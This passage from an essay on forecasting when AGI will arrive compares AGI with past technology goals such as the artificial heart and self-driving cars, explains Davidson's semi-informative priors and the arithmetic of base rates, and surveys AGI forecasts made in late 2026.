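The paradox is less helpful in predicting which parts of office work will be hard. It separates reasoning from perception and movement, but office work also depends on skills that people use without noticing, such as sensing that a client is unhappy or that a figure looks wrong. Some of these skills may be more like perception than reasoning. OpenAI's agents did much better at monitoring training runs than at launching them, which few people would have predicted from how hard the two tasks seem.

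### The same reasons, ten years earlier

Someone who expected driverless cars by 2020 could have given nearly all the reasons that people now give for expecting AGI soon. The product was software, its test results were improving, money was plentiful, a demonstration had gone perfectly and nobody knew of a physical barrier. All of this was true, but the forecast was wrong. These reasons alone cannot establish that AGI will arrive soon.

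Christiano replies that insiders are now the optimists about AI, whereas they were the sceptics about driving. The difference is real, but its strength depends on which insiders a forecaster listens to. The engineers he spoke to privately about driving were doubtful, but Urmson and Musk, also insiders, made hopeful public forecasts. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it, which would make AI insiders optimistic whether or not they were right. Their better record on recent AI progress is stronger evidence than their optimism.

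Christiano's goal was met about three years late, rather than several decades late, and he had been more optimistic than almost everyone he spoke to. The delay is much longer if it is counted from Dickmanns's van in 1987, or if the goal is a car that can go anywhere.

Waymo's cars drove for years with a test driver ready to take over, and removing that driver was the slow step. Coding agents are well past the demonstration stage, because people pay for them and use them every day. But OpenAI's staff had to step in on most of the longer tasks that their agents completed, so agents still need human supervision for work of that length, as Waymo's cars once did.

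## How far the differences should move a forecast

Self-driving cars were a software goal and still came late. A forecaster who lists the ways AGI differs from the hardware goals therefore still has to decide how much each difference should change the forecast.

- It can justify dropping a past goal from the reference class. AI has no blood to clot, so a forecaster may set the artificial heart aside.
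- It can justify a narrower class, such as software goals only.
- It can justify keeping the class but raising the yearly chance of success that the class implies.

Excluding the artificial heart from the comparison doesn't give a date for AGI, and excluding all the hardware goals changes the forecast less than one might expect. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating from few cases: if an outcome occurred in s of n past cases, its chance in the next case is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The artificial heart, the supersonic airliner, the Mars landing, chess, machine translation, speech recognition and self-driving cars all disappointed the people who first forecast them. By Laplace's rule, AGI has an 8/9, or 89%, chance of doing the same. Without the three hardware goals, four cases remain, and the chance is 5/6, or 83%.

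Both figures are too high, because people remember these goals for being late. A fair class would include goals that researchers met on time.

### Davidson's base rate

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) estimated a base rate for AGI. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He asked what chance of AGI by 2036 someone should give if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived.

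Laplace's rule treats each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. After 64 failed years, it gives 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the period to 2036. But the rule starts from a 50% chance in the very first year and implies a 91% chance of success within ten, which is absurd for an ambitious research project. Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the starting chance, 1/N. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is

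1 / (N + n/v).

The number v describes how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. A small v lets failures lower it quickly. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1. If v is 1, the chance of success within the next m years works out as

m / (N + n + m − 1).

With N = 300, 64 failures and 16 years to go, that is 16/379, or 4.2%.

Most of the answer depends on N, which Davidson estimated using four reference classes. He found the most informative class to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and drew from them a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50, allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out. The best data were for notable mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year, but he doubted that proving a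 conjecture resembles building AGI. Technologies that transformed work and society have been so rare that he put the upper limit for an estimate from that class at 1/130. Finally, he checked that the method would not predict implausibly many inventions when applied to everything researchers were trying to build in 2020. He settled on 1/300, with 1/1000 to 1/100 as a reasonable range.

The differences between AGI and hardware goals affect the forecast through its definition of an attempt. An attempt can be a calendar year, or a fixed percentage increase in either all the research done so far or the computing power behind the largest AI systems. These inputs were growing fast, so under the second definition each calendar year contained many attempts.

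| What counts as an attempt | Low starting chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in research done | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036. Counting computing power instead of years raises the central figure almost fourfold. Davidson combined the rows, gave a 10% starting weight to the possibility that AGI can never be built, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

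These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because he deliberately left out all evidence about how close AI systems were to AGI. In 2021 he thought this omission made the near-term figures too high, but given the progress since then, it probably makes them too low.

One of his results weakens the argument that seventy years of failure count heavily against AGI. With a starting chance of 1/300 per year, 64 years of failure lowered the yearly chance only to 1/364. If a goal was always likely to take centuries, a few decades without success are no surprise. So a very low estimate today has to come from a belief that AGI was extremely difficult from the beginning, and the failures since 1956 add little support for it.

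A commenter on *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, a visual guide to the model, called the model useless because nobody can identify a "first trial" of building AGI. The commenter has a point, because AGI may arrive by degrees, and the chance of finishing was surely lower in 1957 than it is now. Davidson tested a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. It gave much lower chances of AGI in the early years, but after a few decades they were within a factor of two of the simple model's, because neither version includes any information about how many steps remain. The simple model is good enough for a forecaster who wants only a starting point.

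### Why four doublings are too many

A forecaster who keeps a base rate and raises it for each difference can easily raise it too far. This illustration assumes a starting rate of 2% a year. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of success within ten years is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ and the average wait is 1/p years.

| Doublings | Yearly chance | Chance within ten years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 18% | 50 years |
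| 1 | 4% | 34% | 25 years |
| 2 | 8% | 57% | 12.5 years |
| 3 | 16% | 83% | 6 years |
| 4 | 32% | 98% | 3 years |

A forecaster might double the yearly chance of AGI once because it is software, once because no authority has to approve it, once because nobody knows of a physical barrier, and once because its scores rise steadily. Together, these four doublings cut the average wait from 50 years to about three. This assumes that 47 of the 50 years came from causes that AGI lacks. Machine translation was also software, needed no approval and faced no hard barrier, yet it came two to six decades after the first forecast.

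The first three differences are largely the same difference. Clotting blocks the artificial heart because the heart touches blood, which software doesn't. Regulators require approval for hearts and airliners because a faulty one can kill people, whereas a faulty program on a test computer doesn't. Being able to fail safely also makes software quick and cheap to test. A forecaster who has raised the chance of AGI because AI developers can fail safely every day has therefore already counted most of the effect of having no certification requirement. The steady rise in scores also overlaps with the other differences, since quick trials are one reason for it.

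Private funding is more clearly a separate difference, because the Mars mission could have had private money without becoming software. The research loop, in which AI helps to build better AI, is also separate, and is the only difference whose size anyone has tried to measure. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled would justify moving a forecast by about one doubling if it held for AI as a whole and lasted, but it covers only well-specified tasks at one company.

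A more careful version of the illustration would treat software, approval and physical barriers as one difference that doubles the yearly chance, then multiply by 1.5 for private funding. The yearly chance is then 6%, and the ten-year chance is 46%. That is much higher than 18%, but AGI would still be more likely than not to take longer than ten years.

A forecaster may also be unsure whether the differences matter at all, and should then average the ten-year chances. With a 25% weight on the 32% yearly rate and a 75% weight on the original 2%, the average is 38%. Davidson combined his own estimates this way. An advantage of the method is that the forecaster can revise the weights as years pass. If five years passed without AGI, the weight on the fast rate would fall from 25% to about 5%, because a 32% yearly chance would have produced AGI by then in about six cases out of seven.

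### A checklist that includes goals met on time

Sceptics object to such adjustments in general because every project is unique in some way. Concorde's makers could have argued that no earlier airliner had two governments behind it, and the artificial heart's makers that their pump already worked. Both claims were true, but neither would have made a forecast more accurate. Still, sceptics who choose flying cars as the precedent can be as selective as optimists who choose the Wright brothers.

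A partial remedy is to write the questions down first and then ask them of every goal, including those that people met on time. The table adds two such goals. President Kennedy promised in 1961 to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, and NASA did it in 1969. The Human Genome Project started in 1990 with a plan to read human DNA in 15 years and finished in 2003, except for some stretches that remained unread until 2022. "Known distance" means that engineers could tell how far they still had to go.

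| Goal | Quick, cheap trials | No approval needed | No known hard barrier | Lasting money | Known distance | Useful despite some failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial heart | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Permanent heart not met |
| Supersonic airliner | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Met in 1976, given up in 2003 |
| Mars landing | No | Mostly | No | No | Yes | No | Not met |
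| Fusion power | No | Mostly | No | Patchy | Partly | No | Not met |
| Machine translation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 to 6 decades late |
| Self-driving cars | Mostly | In some states | Yes | Yes | No | No | At least 3 years late |
| Moon landing | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | On time |
| Human genome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 years early |
| AGI, narrow reading | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | So far | No | In some work | |
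| AGI, wide reading | For software only | No | Unclear | So far | No | Less often | |

The first three columns list the most commonly cited differences, but they do a poor job of separating goals met on time from late ones. Machine translation passes all three and was decades late, while the Moon landing was on time without quick or cheap trials. Sustained funding and a known distance to the goal separate the cases better, because only the two goals met on schedule had both. Chess also fits this pattern, since Simon's forecast failed when nobody knew the distance and Kurzweil's succeeded once programs had ratings.

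The narrow reading of AGI meets the tests in the first three columns and has had enough funding so far. But the remaining distance is unknown, which puts it closer to self-driving cars than to the Moon landing. Forecasts could therefore be too early or too late. Todd found that forecasts of particular AI skills have mostly been too late in recent years. A forecaster should therefore widen the range of dates more than shift it.

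The checklist is not strong evidence by itself. It covers eight past cases, someone who knew the results chose the questions, and several answers are debatable. Nobody can know in advance whether the money will last, and one bad year on the stock market could change the answer for AGI. The checklist is mainly useful for catching arguments that would have failed before, such as the claim that AGI will come soon because it is software.

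### How the definition changes the answer

The last two rows of the table differ because the wide reading of AGI requires robots as well as software. A forecaster using the wide reading should drop most of the adjustment for software. In the illustration, the forecast then stays near 2% a year, or 18% over ten years, compared with 46% under the narrow reading.

The differences matter more when the milestone is narrower than AGI. Some forecasters ask when AI will be able to take over only AI research. That work has nearly all the advantages of software, and the company that builds the system can use it the day it is ready, without waiting for customers to trust it. The milestone is also a little easier to recognize, because the company's own hiring decisions would show that it had been reached.

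Mowshowitz points out that people who quote AGI "timelines" may mean when AGI is created, when it first affects the physical world, or when human decisions stop mattering. Two forecasters can therefore expect the same events and give dates years apart. Anyone comparing forecasts has to check first which milestone each date refers to.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that all the forecasters in the group expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. This is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than give up its AI ones. The forecasters give a 35 to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. A TED-AI is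 better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work, which is close to the narrow reading of AGI. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

The research loop does nearly all the work in their reasoning. They started from METR's findings at Anthropic and calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. They then extended recent trends by several methods:

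- A straight-line extension of AI's research judgement leads to SAR by the end of 2027, even if automation brings no further acceleration.
- An exponential extension of staff's own reports of how much AI helps them leads to mid-2028.
- An extension of Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated leads to late 2027.
- The group's full model, restricted to the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, has a median of February 2027. Requiring the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May as well makes the dates later.

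None of these methods uses a reference class of past technologies, so the artificial heart and Concorde don't affect their forecasts. They cover certification only through the condition that nobody slows AI down on purpose.

The group's own model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November, even with the settings of its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo. Either the model was wrong or the evidence is less solid than it looks. The group looked mainly for faults in the model and reached no firm conclusion about them. The second possibility deserves more weight than the group gave it, because the 1.7 figure depends on METR's subjective judgement that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI.

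Unlike the date of a deferred goal, the AI Futures Project's forecast moved later for a year and then moved earlier. Its 2025 scenario had AI automating all coding at the start of 2027. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, was late 2029. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that median to mid-2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's predicted pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%.

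In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that their older method, extending METR's time horizons, left the distance to the goal unknown, because they could not tell which horizon an Automated Coder would need or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. This measure has a rough endpoint, but the data come largely from staff self-reports.

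Christiano told Patel on 16 November that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. By superintelligence he meant AI much better than humans at almost everything, which humans would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. In 2023 he had given transformative AI a 30% chance within ten years, or about 3.5% a year. The milestones differ and the new figure is conditional, but his yearly estimate has risen almost tenfold.

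In the lectures *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that AI is starting to automate AI research as it has already automated much of mathematics. He did not arrive at his date for superintelligence by adding up AGI's advantages over hardware goals. He also says there is no reference class or quantitative model for the chance of an AI takeover, so any number expresses a subjective opinion. The same is largely true of his date for superintelligence. He joined the board of OpenAI's foundation this year, though he was speaking for himself.

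Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks some people have gone too far. He puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also complains that the METR report should not have changed people's forecasts so much, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

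Larger and less specialised groups expect AGI much later. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters when most panellists would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and a middle date of 2050 if it happens. The superforecasters' middle date was 2047. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the middle date in late July was October 2032 for a "general" AI, which has to seem human in a long conversation, pass difficult exams and guide a robot through assembling a model car. The middle date was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI, which mostly has to pass tests on a computer.

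| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Part played by the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | SAR: replaces human AI researchers | 2027 | Research loop is central |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | TED-AI: all white-collar work | 35 to 65% before 2028 | Research loop is central |
| Christiano, November | Much better than humans at almost everything | About 1/3 within a year, without a slowdown | Research loop is central |
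| Mowshowitz, November | SAR | Under 50% in 2027 | Research loop, plus companies' own reports |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 | Not visible in the median |
| Metaculus, July | "General" AI, including a robot task | October 2032 | Not visible in the median |

The experts' combined medians imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, or close to 2% a year. This is the starting rate in the illustration above, before any adjustment for how AGI differs from earlier goals. The panel may have reached it by quite different reasoning, but its forecast is about the same as one that gives those differences no weight.

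Definitions do not explain the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project. The project gives TED-AI about the same chance before 2028 as the panel gives its own milestone by 2050, even though TED-AI is harder because it has to beat top experts and not only the 90th percentile. Some of the gap may come from the panel's wait for general agreement, and some from the panel answering half a year before METR's report. But Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying that before the report his median for SAR was around 2030, so the two groups were already some twenty years apart.

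The November forecasts are also less independent than their number suggests. The AI Futures Project says METR's report was its biggest single source, and METR's estimate rests partly on evidence that Anthropic removed before publication. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the forecasters as a small world, most of whom still think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. It quotes a sceptic who found that the report "is missing too much". Three forecasts that moved for the same reason count for little more than one, just as the advantages of software count for little more when they are given three names.

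Many short-timeline forecasts also use METR's time horizons and so share any flaws in them. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, wants forecasters to switch to records of real work. But those records come from only two companies, and the differences between AGI and hardware goals are greatest in AI companies' research.
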